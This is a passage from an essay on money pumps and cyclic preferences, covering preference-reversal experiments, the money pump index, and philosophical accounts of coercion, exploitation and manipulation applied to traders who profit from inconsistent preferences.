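Trading experience hardly helped. With selling prices, reversals of the usual kind fell slightly, but reversals of the opposite kind increased, so the total rose from 59 to 61. With buying prices, almost nothing changed.

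The students did learn something, though. In the first round they asked on average £1.46 more for the riskier bet than they offered to pay for it, and by the sixth round the difference was only 53p. Loomes and colleagues suggest why this gap shrank while the reversals persisted. A seller who asks too much in the hope of a bargain misses a sale she would have liked, and she learns this from the auction result. But she can't learn from an auction for one bet that her price conflicts with a choice she would make between that bet and another, so she can understand how the auction works and still set prices that produce reversals.

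An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether did find fewer reversals after repeated auctions. Loomes and colleagues suspect that subjects' prices may have drifted towards the market price, which people tend to use as a cue when they are unsure what something is worth. In Cox and Grether's auctions, the market price came from the low end of what sellers asked, so drifting towards it would lower prices, and the riskier bet's price would have the most room to fall. The answers of someone who follows the market price look more consistent, even though she has neither discovered a mistake nor given in to anyone.

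The students at East Anglia lost nothing by their reversals, and nobody told them about the conflict. Their results therefore suggest that practice alone did not change the pumped subjects, but they don't show whether those subjects changed because of their losses or because they discovered the conflict. Cherry and Shogren's hypothetical lessons suggest that it was the discovery.

Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, gave people information without any penalty. They used the bets from Lichtenstein's interview, but with cents instead of points, so the riskier bet could win $16 and the safer one $4. Before making any decisions, 42 of the 77 subjects watched the experimenters play each bet ten times. Among the watchers who chose the safer bet and priced the two bets differently, 7 of 26 priced the riskier bet higher, compared with 9 of 16 among such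 subjects who had not watched.

The subjects who had watched the bets play out became more consistent as a group by overpricing the safer bet. Those who chose it asked $5.16 for it on average, although it can never pay more than $4. The average among those who chose it without having watched was a sensible $3.94. Both groups priced the riskier bet about the same. The watchers' greater consistency arose without any pressure, but it was no sign that they understood the bets better.

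### Seeing the conflict and deciding what to do

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed people their inconsistencies directly and let them decide whether to revise their choices. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some choices presented the same gamble in two ways, for instance once in two stages and once with the chances from both stages combined. Each student received $40.25 a session, and no one lost money for being inconsistent.

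When a student answered the two questions differently, the researchers put both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to make the same choice in both or different ones. The student could then change either answer, both or neither. A student whose choices formed a cycle could rank the options or decline to. The researchers invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later to repeat the whole procedure, and 237 came.

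Among the Cornell students who came back, cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of the cases in which they could have occurred. Inconsistencies between different presentations of the same gamble fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Benjamin and colleagues interpret most of the original violations as mistakes. Unlike Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects, the Cornell students had not first endorsed any axiom.

To check whether students changed their answers just because the question hinted that they should, the researchers asked them, about half the time, to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students revised only 1.9% of these pairs, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so they were not just changing whatever the researchers drew attention to. They might still have revised inconsistent pairs because they recognised them as the kind that researchers disapprove of.

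The results for one axiom make it less likely that the students were only trying to please. Benjamin and colleagues call this axiom Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals, and it concerns whether comparisons with what might have happened should affect a choice. The students' inconsistencies involving this axiom did not decrease in either session. Students who were only trying to please would presumably have given these up too, unless they found them harder to spot.

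So people who lose nothing by keeping an inconsistency often choose to remove it, but not always. The Cornell students gained nothing by changing their choices, so their changes are better evidence of correction than Chu and Chu's experiment provides. They are weaker evidence of what someone would do with real money at stake. The Cornell conflicts were also between one choice and another, so a student could remove them just by choosing differently. Lichtenstein's student had to reject a price that he still considered right. He also had only half an hour, while the Cornell students had long sessions and some had several weeks.

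To distinguish the two motives more clearly, experimenters could money-pump people until their answers became consistent, then tell them the pumping was over and let them return to their original answers. Those who had only complied would have good reason to switch back.

### How much a pumper could take from a household

Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about everyday life from the pumping experiments. They argue that open money pumping is rare outside the laboratory, except in confidence tricks. People protect themselves from these tricks by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, and probably not by making their preferences consistent. Professional traders do exploit inconsistent prices, but ordinary consumers feel the effects only indirectly.

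Economists have tried to measure how vulnerable people would be to someone who set out to exploit them. In 2011 Echenique and colleagues proposed the money pump index, which applies the idea to records of what people buy. The following example is adapted from *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026). Suppose bread costs $1 and coffee $2 in the first week, and a shopper buys one loaf and two packets of coffee. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys two loaves and one packet. She spends $5 each week, although she could have bought the other week's basket for $4. Her purchases imply that she prefers each basket to the other.

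A pumper who knew her plans could sell her the basket she wants each week for $5 while buying the other basket for $4. After two weeks he would have bought and sold exactly the same goods and made $2. The index divides his profit by what she spent over the cycle:

money pump index = ($1 + $1) / ($5 + $5) = 20%.

Averaging over all the cycles in a record quickly becomes impractical as the number of purchases grows. With 25 purchases, there are already more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten. Echenique and colleagues therefore looked only at cycles of up to four purchases. In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) found a way to estimate the average over cycles of every length by drawing random orderings of the purchases and examining the cycles each ordering generates.

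Kader applied the method to the same supermarket records, which cover 26 weeks of grocery shopping by 494 households, of whom 396 made inconsistent purchases. Their index averaged 6.07%, compared with 6.10% when one counts only the short cycles, so the earlier shortcut had made almost no difference to the average. The index was below 5.5% for half of the inconsistent households and above 8% for a quarter, and the highest was 27.8%.

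These figures are easy to overstate. They give a share of what a household spent on the purchases in a typical cycle, not of its whole grocery budget. The index also assumes that tastes stay the same for half a year. A family that buys more ice cream in a hot week, when it happens to be more expensive, could look inconsistent without having any conflict in its preferences. Nobody collected the money, either, and nobody has offered the shopper with the bread and coffee the kind of losing trades that Lichtenstein's student accepted.

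She does lose money, however. Lanier and colleagues measure the total a pumper could take, rather than an average over cycles, and prove that it equals the most the shopper could have saved by buying the same baskets in a different order. The bread and coffee would have cost her $8 instead of $10. She therefore has a reason to reorder her purchases even if no pumper ever appears, and she can do so without changing what she wants. To exploit her in the short run, a pumper must know what she is going to buy and at what prices. Lanier and colleagues show that in the long run he needs to know only how often the various prices and purchases occur.

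Competition among traders offers further protection. Suppose several traders had discovered Lichtenstein's student. One who sold him A for 550 points and bought B back for 401 would make 149 points a round, so rivals could still profit by selling him A for 540 or paying him 410 for B. If he could compare their offers, they would compete until the two prices were nearly the same. He could then go round the cycle as often as he liked for little more than the traders' costs, and would have hardly any reason to change his inconsistent preferences. This protection fails when he can't compare prices or deals with only one trader, as Chu and Chu's participants did with their experimenter. That is why a confidence trickster tries to keep a victim from consulting anyone else.

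## The robber, the slave owner and the island employer: whether a money pump is a threat or an offer

Lichtenstein's student could have stopped trading whenever he liked, while Chu and Chu's participants had to make their losing trades. The student's freedom to stop doesn't by itself show that he wasn't coerced, since a robber's victim can also refuse if she is willing to take the consequences. Philosophers have tried to work out what counts as coercion, mostly by arguing about robbers, slave owners and employers.

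### Nozick's conditions

Most of this work goes back to an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about something that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
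4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make it less likely that P will do what he announced.

On Nozick's account, a coercer gets the victim not to do some action A. In a robbery, A is keeping the wallet. The coercer must work through the victim's will, so locking someone in a room isn't coercion, even if it stops them from doing A. If the victim refuses to comply, the robber has only attempted coercion. Some later writers reject both restrictions.

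Condition 1 already separates the dean from a robber. The dean would rather the professor kept his cyclic preferences, so on Nozick's account he has not coerced the professor into repairing them, whether or not he coerced him into the trades.

The conditions do not yet separate threats from offers, because both have the same form:

P will bring about C if and only if Q does A.

The robber will harm the passer-by (C) if she keeps her wallet (A), and a shopkeeper will hand over the goods (C) if the customer pays for them (A). Even "your money or your life" could come from a drug company selling a cure. To tell a threat from an offer, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. For the passer-by, that outcome is being hurt. Normally she could keep her wallet without anyone hurting her, so refusing the robber would leave her worse off than normal, which makes his proposal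 a threat. A customer who turns down a package holiday gets no holiday, but nobody normally gives her holidays for free, so the salesman has made an offer.

By this test, the dean makes offers, because refusing them does not make the professor worse off, as refusing a threat would. If he refuses to exchange contract A and $20 for contract C, he keeps A, which he already had. The same is true if we treat the whole afternoon as a single proposal. If he refuses everything, he keeps A and all his money, and if he accepts everything, he still has A but is $60 poorer.

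### The slave owner's proposal

The comparison with what is normal becomes difficult when "normal" has two meanings. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he promises not to beat him tomorrow if the slave does A. This is an offer on a predictive baseline, which is what would have happened anyway, because the slave could expect a beating. It is a threat on a moral baseline, which is what ought to happen, because the owner should not beat him at all. Most people would say the owner coerces him.

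The moral baseline seems to give the wrong answer in another of Nozick's examples. A dealer who normally sells an addict his dose for $20 now says he will sell it only if the addict also does an unpleasant task. If morality requires the dealer to sell no drugs, then withholding the dose leaves the addict no worse off than he would be if the dealer acted morally. Yet the dealer's proposal still looks like a threat. When the normal and moral baselines differ, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, on which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the normal one, on which he gets his dose for $20.

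Cyclic preferences cause trouble for this rule. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) counts a proposal as an offer only if the recipient prefers moving into the situation it creates, and as a threat if he strongly prefers not to. Just before each exchange, the professor would say that he wants the dean to propose it, but asked about the afternoon as a whole, he would say that he would rather never have met the dean. Both are real preferences, so his preferences can't settle which baseline to use.

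Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies mainly on the moral baseline and proposes a two-part test. First, the proposer must indicate that, if the recipient refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. Second, the recipient must have no reasonable alternative to giving in. This second requirement excludes trivial threats and depends on what the coercer demands. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable alternative to signing a contract, but she would still have a reasonable alternative to committing murder. As Kiener puts it, the victim must be morally entitled to give in.

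Much then depends on what rights people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out that if a drowning person has no right to an easy rescue, a passer-by could demand an exorbitant price to save her without threatening her, and so without coercing her.

Critics object that this gets the order of explanation wrong. Zimmerman observes that socialists and defenders of capitalism have long argued over whether wage bargains are coercive because both sides think coercion would count against the bargains. If we first had to show that the bargains were wrong, calling them coercive would add nothing. Likewise, if a pumper coerces people only when he has no right to make his offers, coercion can't be the reason he has no right to make them.

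### Two employers on an island

Zimmerman keeps the predictive baseline and accepts that the slave owner makes an offer. He argues that the offer is coercive because the owner also prevents the slave from being free, which the slave would much prefer.

Zimmerman supports this with two cases. Employer A kidnaps a worker and abandons him on the beach of an island where A has a factory. The jobs there are far worse than those on the mainland, and A plans to offer him one the next day so that he won't starve. Employer B, who owns the only other factory and had nothing to do with the kidnapping, finds the worker first and offers him an equally bad job. Either offer is better than starving, and both employers would be exploiting the worker's misfortune. But only A would coerce him, because only A has stopped him from looking for work on the mainland. For Zimmerman, an offer coerces if the recipient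 would strongly prefer a different starting point, that starting point is feasible, and the proposer actively prevents him from having it.

The proposer can do the preventing well before he makes the offer. In another of Zimmerman's examples, a man knows that an acquaintance who can't swim is going boating, and removes the lifejacket from the boat. When the boat capsizes, the man offers to rescue his acquaintance in return for his life savings. Zimmerman regards this as coercive even though the man didn't push him into the water. Similarly, someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an outrageous price coerces his customers, but he would only be exploiting them if he charged that price because an accident had destroyed everyone else's stock.

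Intentions may matter as well. One prosecutor brings a serious charge because he thinks he can prove it, and later offers a plea bargain. Another knows his case is weak, but brings the charge to frighten the defendant into accepting a plea bargain. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, but he is unsure whether coercion always requires such an intention.

A short encyclopedia entry with the same title as Zimmerman's paper, *Coercive Wage Offers*, reports an objection by Lawrence Alexander. Capitalists could give all their capital to their workers, who would presumably prefer that. If refusing counts as preventing the workers from having the capital, practically every wage offer is coercive. Zimmerman distinguishes preventing something from merely not helping to bring it about, but he leaves open whether capitalists who keep control of their capital are preventing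 workers from having it or merely not helping them get it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different doubt, that the dispute may be mostly about words. If anything coerces the kidnapped worker, it is what A does to keep him from better jobs, and the job offer only takes advantage of it. For money pumps, this means looking beyond the trades to whatever the pumper did to keep the agent from something better.

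Harry Frankfurt found a further problem with baselines that depend on what the proposer usually does. A butcher who raises his prices leaves a customer worse off than usual if she refuses to pay, but he hasn't threatened her. Zimmerman responds by comparing her situation with what she could do for herself if the butcher had proposed nothing. If she can buy meat elsewhere, his new price is merely unattractive. Frankfurt himself argues that the butcher threatens her only if she depends on him for something she needs and he takes improper advantage of the power this gives him.

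Later in the same essay Frankfurt gives a more demanding account, on which a threat coerces someone only if it gives her an irresistible desire to avoid the penalty and she would prefer not to act on that desire. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, doubts that victims usually meet the second condition. Someone who hands over her money to save her life wholeheartedly wants to live, but she objects to having to choose between her money and her life.

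### The coercer's power and responsibility

Scott Anderson thinks that most of these accounts pay too much attention to the victim. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* he points out that Nozick requires the coercer only to convey a threat with certain beliefs and intentions. A bookseller who won't sell a first edition unless the buyer pays more might meet these requirements, and so could a child with a water pistol. The gunman differs from both because he has the power to do serious harm while losing little himself.

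Power also explains why it makes sense to give in. Carrying out a threat after the victim has refused usually brings the threatener some risk and no benefit, so a rational victim could ignore him if she were sure that he was rational too. But when he can easily hurt her badly, it would be unwise to test whether he is. Unlike a natural disaster, he is also still there afterwards and can raise or repeat his demand. Anderson notes that giving in may strengthen his position.

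Anderson sees no need to decide whether an act is wrong before calling it coercive. A police officer who threatens an armed robber with violence unless he stops uses much the same technique as the robber. Anderson calls both coercive, although the officer may be doing nothing wrong.

White thinks that whether coercion is wrong often depends on whether the coercer has a right to do what he threatens. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who is late with his reports, but not to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. In that case the permissible threat puts more pressure on him, so pressure can't explain the difference.

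White argues that wrongful coercion shifts responsibility from the coercer to the victim. A mugger who threatens to shoot her victim unless he hands over his wallet makes him responsible for ensuring that she doesn't shoot, when that responsibility is hers. A supervisor who threatens dismissal need not be giving up any responsibility of this kind. White extends the idea to blackmail. Someone may be free to tell a husband about his wife's affair, but he should decide whether to do so by asking whether the harm is justified. If he offers to keep quiet for money, he bases that decision on her willingness to pay instead.

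White also discusses A. J. Julius's broader view that it is wrong to set out to make someone do something unless one can expect her to do it for reasons independent of oneself. White thinks this is too strong. A coach who makes latecomers run laps gives her players a new reason to be punctual and wrongs none of them.

The disagreement affects when it is acceptable to use losses to push an agent into having consistent preferences. On Julius's view, doing so is suspect unless the pumper can expect the agent to change because its preferences conflict, rather than because keeping them has become expensive. On White's view, whether it is acceptable depends on what the pumper threatens to do and whether he may make doing it conditional on the agent's response.

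### Five pumpers

These accounts come from debates about robbery, wages and blackmail, so applying them to money pumps means extending them. Take the pizza customer and his cyclic preferences again, and suppose that each round of trades now costs him $10. He might meet any of these sellers:

- The passing trader takes him round the cycle once and leaves town.
- The persistent trader announces that he will come back every day with the same trades until the customer's preferences are consistent. The customer remains free to refuse them or walk away.
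- The jailer locks the shop door so that he can sell the customer the trades, and unlocks it at closing time whether or not the customer has traded.
- The planter gave the customer his cyclic preferences in the first place, through misleading advertisements, so that he could profit from them later.
- The extorter says "change your ranking or I will ruin you", and has the means to do it.

The passing trader, the jailer and the planter want the customer to trade, while the persistent trader and the extorter want him to change his preferences. The table shows whether each seller who succeeds has coerced the customer into doing what the seller wanted.

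| | Passing trader | Persistent trader | Jailer | Planter | Extorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | No | Depends on the baseline | No | No | Yes |
| Wertheimer | No | No, while the customer can walk away | No, because he can refuse to trade | No | Yes, if the ruin would violate his rights and he has no reasonable way out |
| Zimmerman | No | Only if he would keep trading and lose a lot | Yes | Yes, if he would strongly prefer his old tastes | Yes |
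| Frankfurt | No | No | No | Only if he can't resist the trades and wishes he could | Only if his fear is irresistible and he would rather not act on it |
| Anderson | No | No, while the customer can walk away | Only into staying | No | Yes |
| White | No | Only if the pumping is wrong | No | No | Yes, if the ruin would be wrong |

Everyone agrees that the passing trader does not coerce the customer. The customer loses nothing by refusing, and the trader has neither blocked a better option nor made the customer responsible for the trader's good behaviour.

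The persistent trader resembles the slave owner. On the first day, he proposes to make the customer's life worse than it has been. After a year of daily trades, losing $10 a day has become normal, so a promise to stop if the customer changes is an offer on the predictive baseline. It is still a threat on the moral baseline, but only if he had no right to make the trades. White's account also depends on whether he had that right. If the trader may sell to anyone who wants to buy, he is like the coach. If it is wrong to keep taking money from someone so confused, he ought to stop without being made to, and he has left it to the customer to make him stop. Anderson would ask what power he has over a customer who can close the door.

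The accounts disagree about the jailer because he uses force but does not make the customer's release depend on trading. He meets Zimmerman's conditions, since he keeps the customer from leaving in order to sell to him. For Nozick, locking a door is force, not a threat, and the customer gets out at closing time whether or not he trades. White would object to the locked door, but the customer is not responsible for whether it opens. Wertheimer can say that the jailer violates the customer's rights, but keeping his slice is still a reasonable alternative to trading. Anderson is willing to count force as coercion, but the jailer has forced the customer only to stay, not to buy. If the jailer offered to unlock the door in return for a trade, that would be a threat on nearly all of these accounts.

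Zimmerman's lifejacket example fits the planter. By misleading the customer, he removed the protection of consistent preferences, and then profited from its absence. The other accounts mostly focus on the moment of the trade, which follows a deception but involves no threat. The comparison with the lifejacket is imperfect, because a drowning man needs rescuing and the customer only wants a different pizza. Zimmerman's test also depends on whether the customer would strongly prefer his earlier situation, and the planter has altered the preferences that decide this. A customer who loves his new tastes may not want the old ones back. If he can't resist the new tastes and wishes he didn't act on them, he meets both conditions in Frankfurt's later account.

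The extorter comes closest to an ordinary robber. The accounts differ about him mainly when the ruin would be lawful, for example if he is the customer's landlord and would decline to renew the lease. Wertheimer would then find no threat, unless the customer has some right to stay. White could still object, as he does to the blackmailer, if a tenant's taste in pizza is irrelevant to how a landlord should decide about leases. For Anderson, it is enough for coercion that the landlord uses his power to constrain the customer.

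The extorter may change what the customer orders without changing what he prefers, just as Lichtenstein's student could have stated an insincere price.

### Exploitation without a threat

An ordinary money pump, in which the seller has done nothing but propose trades, is therefore a series of offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's version, in which the professor pays $20 to keep the contract he already has, is harder to classify. The dean in effect tells the professor to pay or be offered contract B. If the professor refuses, he can expect to accept B and end up worse off than if the dean had stayed away, which is how a threat works.

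But the dean proposes to make an offer that the professor could turn down. The professor pays to avoid a harm he would bring about himself. This still counts as a threat under the predictive baseline, but not under the moral baseline, provided the dean has a right to make offers. The moral baseline seems the better guide here, because under the predictive baseline a pastry shop would threaten a dieter by putting a cake in the window if the dieter would gladly have paid the shop not to.

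If something is wrong with an ordinary pump, it must be something else, and exploitation is the obvious candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exploitation as the stronger party using its bargaining position to keep most or all of the gains from dealing with the weaker one. Employer B does this to the worker on the beach, who at least gets enough to live on. The professor's case is more extreme. Each exchange gives him something he values more than $20, so the dean could claim that each one leaves the professor a share of the gain. But the whole round produces no gains to share, because the professor ends up with the contract he started with and the dean has $60 of his money.

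Whether the dean takes unfair advantage depends partly on what he knows. Dougherty's kindly ice-cream seller may take Jones's money without noticing that her trades bring her back to where she started. The dean, however, knows what the professor will do, and hints at the next contract only once the professor has paid for the last one. He is much more like a shopkeeper who notices that a customer can't add up and keeps the overpayment.

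A money pump might instead be a form of manipulation, which Kiener treats as distinct from both coercion and persuasion. The dean's hints look manipulative because they keep the professor's attention on two contracts at a time, when comparing all three might have warned him. This charge is much weaker if the dean announces his whole plan beforehand, as he does in the versions with foresight, because the professor then knows what is coming and pays anyway. The charge of exploitation still applies, because someone can take unfair advantage of a weakness openly.

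If a pumper exploits or manipulates the professor without threatening him, the professor may change his preferences because he was wronged, without having been coerced into changing them. Similarly, if someone stops lending money to a cousin who cheated him, we wouldn't say that the cousin forced him to become more careful.

### When offers add up

All this assumes that if the customer can refuse each offer, he can refuse them all, which a defender of the customer can deny. Suppose the persistent trader comes back every day. Each trade is cheap and welcome, and the customer could easily refuse it. After a year he has lost $3,650, and after ten years perhaps his savings. Each time, he had a reasonable alternative to accepting. But if he decides on each trade separately, and his preferences always favour the next one, he was never going to refuse them all, and his real alternatives were to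 lose his savings or to change his preferences.

A series can have a property that its members lack. *Coercive Wage Offers* describes an argument of this kind by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Each worker may be free to leave the working class, because there are more ways out than workers trying to take them, but workers as a group may still be unfree, because they could not all leave. Similarly, the customer may be free to refuse any single trade without being free to refuse every trade for ten years.

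Offers may coerce too. Joel Feinberg, in the passage that Kiener quotes, holds that an offer coerces when it leaves someone "no choice" but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. His example is a millionaire who will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she sleeps with him. The millionaire did not make the child ill or the mother poor. If he nonetheless coerces her, then the fact that the persistent trader only makes offers is a weak defence against the charge of coercion.

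Joan McGregor's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also supports the objection. She argues that comparing people with a baseline overlooks the power one party may have over the other. On her view, someone coerces another person by taking advantage of superior bargaining power, when the weaker party depends on him and he can influence whether they suffer some serious evil. A trader who can drain a customer's savings whenever he chooses to call seems to have something like that power.

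However, the mother's child may die if she refuses the millionaire, whereas the customer can refuse the trader any number of times and keep his slice and his money. For the customer, the unacceptable consequence comes from accepting. He isn't dependent on the trader in McGregor's sense either, since he needs nothing that the trader sells. His own preference for the next slice keeps him from refusing. The trader is therefore more like a publican who goes on serving an alcoholic than like the millionaire. The publican may ruin his customer and deserve severe criticism for it, but he does not make the customer worse off for stopping drinking.

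The objection is stronger when the trader, and not only the customer's preferences, makes it hard to refuse. For example, the trader may keep ringing the customer's doorbell and following him to work after being told to stay away. The customer has a right to be left in peace, and the trader proposes to withhold that until the customer changes his preferences. This is the slave owner's proposal on a smaller scale, and it is coercive on Wertheimer's test if the customer has no other reasonable way to get rid of the trader. The coercion has little to do with the trades, since a man who harassed his neighbour until she changed her religion would be coercing her in the same way.

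Without such harassment, the objection makes it harder to describe repair as submission. It relies on the claim that the customer, given his preferences, cannot keep refusing offers that will ruin him. If that is true, he has a reason to change those preferences, or at least his habit of deciding on each trade separately, whether or not the trader has wronged him.

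## A trader who gains from one way of removing the inconsistency

The persistent trader and the extorter wanted the pizza customer to make his preferences consistent, but they didn't care which pizza he ended up liking best. A seller with a particular product to sell would care. He could try to influence the result because, as with the pizzas, there are three ways to break the cycle, and each ranks a different option first.

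In an invented example, a customer prefers Assam tea to Bancha, Bancha to Ceylon, and Ceylon to Assam. She would pay up to $9 to swap a tin of Bancha for Assam, up to $5 to swap Ceylon for Bancha, and up to $1 to swap Assam for Ceylon. If she had to give up one of these preferences, the natural choice would be the last, which matters least to her. She would then rank Assam first, Bancha second and Ceylon third.

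Her tea merchant, however, has a warehouse full of Bancha. He charges her $9 to swap Bancha for Assam and one cent for each of the other two swaps, so a round costs her $9.02 and leaves her with the Bancha she started with. After a few rounds she checks her receipts and sees that she spent nearly all the money on getting Assam, so she drops her preference for Assam over Bancha. She now ranks Bancha first, Ceylon second and Assam third. This removes the cycle, but she has given up her strongest preference, and the merchant who set the prices has gained a regular customer for his Bancha.

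### Blaming the most expensive trade

The customer's rule was to revise whichever preference had cost her most. But the $9 payment by itself was no loss, since she got something she valued at $9. She lost money because she completed the full cycle of trades, which she would not have done if any one of the three preferences had been missing. Her receipts are evidence that the three preferences are inconsistent, but how the cost divides among them reflects only what the merchant chose to charge.

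The merchant can never charge more for a swap than she is willing to pay, so he can charge a lot only when her preference is strong. A merchant who had no plan and charged as much as he could for every swap would take $9, $5 and $1. Under her rule, she would again have to stop preferring Assam to Bancha. The rule therefore tends to remove strong preferences even when nobody is trying to influence which one she drops.

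A merchant who does have a plan can use the rule to produce any of the three rankings.

| What the merchant wants to sell | What he charges | Preference she gives up | Her new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bancha | $9 to swap Bancha for Assam, a cent for the others | Assam over Bancha | Bancha, Ceylon, Assam |
| Ceylon | $5 to swap Ceylon for Bancha, a cent for the others | Bancha over Ceylon | Ceylon, Assam, Bancha |
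| Assam | $1 to swap Assam for Ceylon, a cent for the others | Ceylon over Assam | Assam, Bancha, Ceylon |

Unlike the dean, this merchant wants his customer to change her preferences, so he meets Nozick's first condition for coercion. But he too only makes offers, and he gets what he wants because she draws the wrong conclusion from his prices.

### The size of each repair

Giving up the weakest preference looks like the smallest possible change, but that depends on how one measures it. Write d(A, B) for the most the customer would pay to have Assam instead of Bancha, and count the amount as negative if she would pay for the opposite swap. If each tea has a fixed value to her in dollars, d(A, B) is the value of Assam minus the value of Bancha, and likewise for the other pairs. The values then cancel when one adds up the whole cycle:

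d(A, B) + d(B, C) + d(C, A) = 0.

Her amounts add up to 9 + 5 + 1 = 15.

Reversing her weakest preference is therefore not enough to protect her. Suppose she now prefers Assam to Ceylon, but only by $1, and her other preferences stay the same. Starting with Ceylon, she would pay $5 for Bancha and another $9 for Assam. She would then trade her Assam for Ceylon and $2, leaving her with the tea she started with and $12 less. To be safe, she must value Assam $14 above Ceylon, so d(C, A) has to go from 1 to −14.

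That is a change of $15. If she instead reverses her preference for Assam over Bancha, d(A, B) has to go from 9 to −6, and if she reverses her preference for Bancha over Ceylon, d(B, C) has to go from 5 to −10. Those changes are also $15 each, so all three repairs are the same size in money. She could also take $5 off each amount, which leaves 4, 0 and −4. Assam would then come first, with Bancha and Ceylon equal behind it.

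So we can't justify dropping the weakest preference by saying that it requires the least change. A better reason is that she cares least about it. *One path to coherence*, an essay on how agents might resolve their inconsistencies, suggests that looking for a correct answer is hopeless, because an agent whose own preferences contained one wouldn't have a cycle. That is right if she considers only the three preferences in the cycle, but she has others. If she generally likes malty drinks and dislikes grassy ones, that is a reason to keep Assam above Bancha, whatever the merchant charges. The essay itself recommends, in a note, that people first check whether their other preferences settle the matter. They may not. Lichtenstein's student, for example, thought about each repair she proposed and rejected them all.

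### Repairs that reverse nothing

The customer might reply that the merchant has misdescribed what she wants and that her preferences contain no cycle. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critical response to Gustafsson's book, imagines someone who keeps paying to travel round the same cities, perhaps because he cares about the journeys and not about which city he is in. A contributor to *a confusion about preference orderings*, a LessWrong discussion, makes the same suggestion about whole histories of the world. An agent content to go round forever may like that history best, and standard decision theory then counts it as rational even if it pays for every round. On this view, the customer ranks sequences of trades rather than teas, and that ranking need not contain a cycle.

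Such a redescription is honest if it picks out something she cares about in other choices too. Someone who wants variety will drink some of each tea before swapping it. If she owned all three tins, she would go round the cycle at home for free, and she would be annoyed with a merchant who exchanged three sealed tins in a minute. If she happily pays for such an exchange, she can't be after variety. She might enjoy the swapping itself, but then she should be willing to pay $9.02 for the complete round if the merchant describes it beforehand. If she would refuse, and the supposed taste for swapping affects nothing else she does, she is making excuses. Without some such limit, anyone could redescribe any series of choices as consistent, and the demand for coherence would rule out nothing.

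*On Money-Pump Arguments* also argues that if the pumper controls how his victim interprets the trades, it is no surprise that he can exploit her. The tea merchant has some of this control, because his prices lead her to see the $9 as the cost of liking Assam. If he would rather keep pumping her than sell Bancha, he could instead print "tasting tour" on the receipt, which would give her a redescription of the trades that keeps her coming back.

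*One path to coherence* describes another way to keep the cycle, in which the agent ranks its own responses to situations instead of outcomes. The customer's preferences would then be rules, such as "when I have Bancha and someone offers me Assam, accept", and she would satisfy them each time she followed one. Her behaviour would stay the same but become coherent, because she would no longer mind where it led. The essay notes that she would still lose $9.02 a round. It adds that people would probably not endorse such a change, because their preferences about the world are so connected that turning one cycle into rules would turn other preferences into rules too.

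People hold rules like these honestly when they care more about how they respond than about what they get. For example, someone might accept any gift from a neighbour because refusing would be rude. It is hard to believe that the tea customer feels this way about swapping tins. She adopted the rule to answer the charge of inconsistency, and she still complains when her money runs out.

She could also stop minding the payments, as a sceptic proposed for the professor. People pay for merry-go-rounds, which return them to where they got on, and nobody thinks they have been cheated. But the tea customer still checks her change at the grocer's, which makes her claim not to mind less convincing. Of all the repairs, this one would suit an ordinary pumper best, since he could go on collecting the money and she would have no complaint.

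### Trading on the change itself

Edward McClennen, the main advocate of resolute choice, doubts that people in the customer's position need to repair anything. McClennen (2009), in *Exploitable Preference Changes*, argues that money pumps work only on victims who reason by backward induction from the offers to come, and that the victims have no good reason to do so. His examples are pumps against people who violate either of two axioms other than transitivity. One requires that adding an option to a menu not change how someone ranks the options already there. The other requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another keep that preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both. If McClennen is right, a rational person can drop either axiom without practical harm.

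His argument doesn't transfer easily to cyclic preferences, because Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's later money pump needs only a weak form of backward induction. McClennen's argument also does little to help the tea customer, who takes each swap as it comes and revises her preferences afterwards, without reasoning backwards. If she adopted resolute choice instead, the merchant would have no receipts to steer her with.

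Making her preferences consistent may not protect her either, because a merchant who foresees the change can profit from it. Just before she revises them, he trades her Assam for her Bancha plus $9 one last time. Once she prefers Bancha to Assam by $6, he trades the Bancha back for the Assam plus $6. She ends up with the same tin she started with and $15 less.

She would have lost the same $15 in this last exchange even if her preferences had been coherent both before and after the change. If the merchant could also change her back, he could repeat the trick indefinitely, even though her preferences would be consistent at every moment. Her earlier and later selves would be like Rabinowicz's married couple. She could protect herself by putting off trading while her tastes are in doubt, but that is difficult if she doesn't know that someone is changing them.

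### The fox and the tea drinker

If the customer is now content with Bancha, the merchant may ask what she has to complain about, since she is getting the tea she likes best. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) addresses this kind of defence. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences that adjust to the available options in this way adaptive. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor justification for keeping them from him. If satisfying people's wants were all that mattered, though, keeping them from him would do him no harm.

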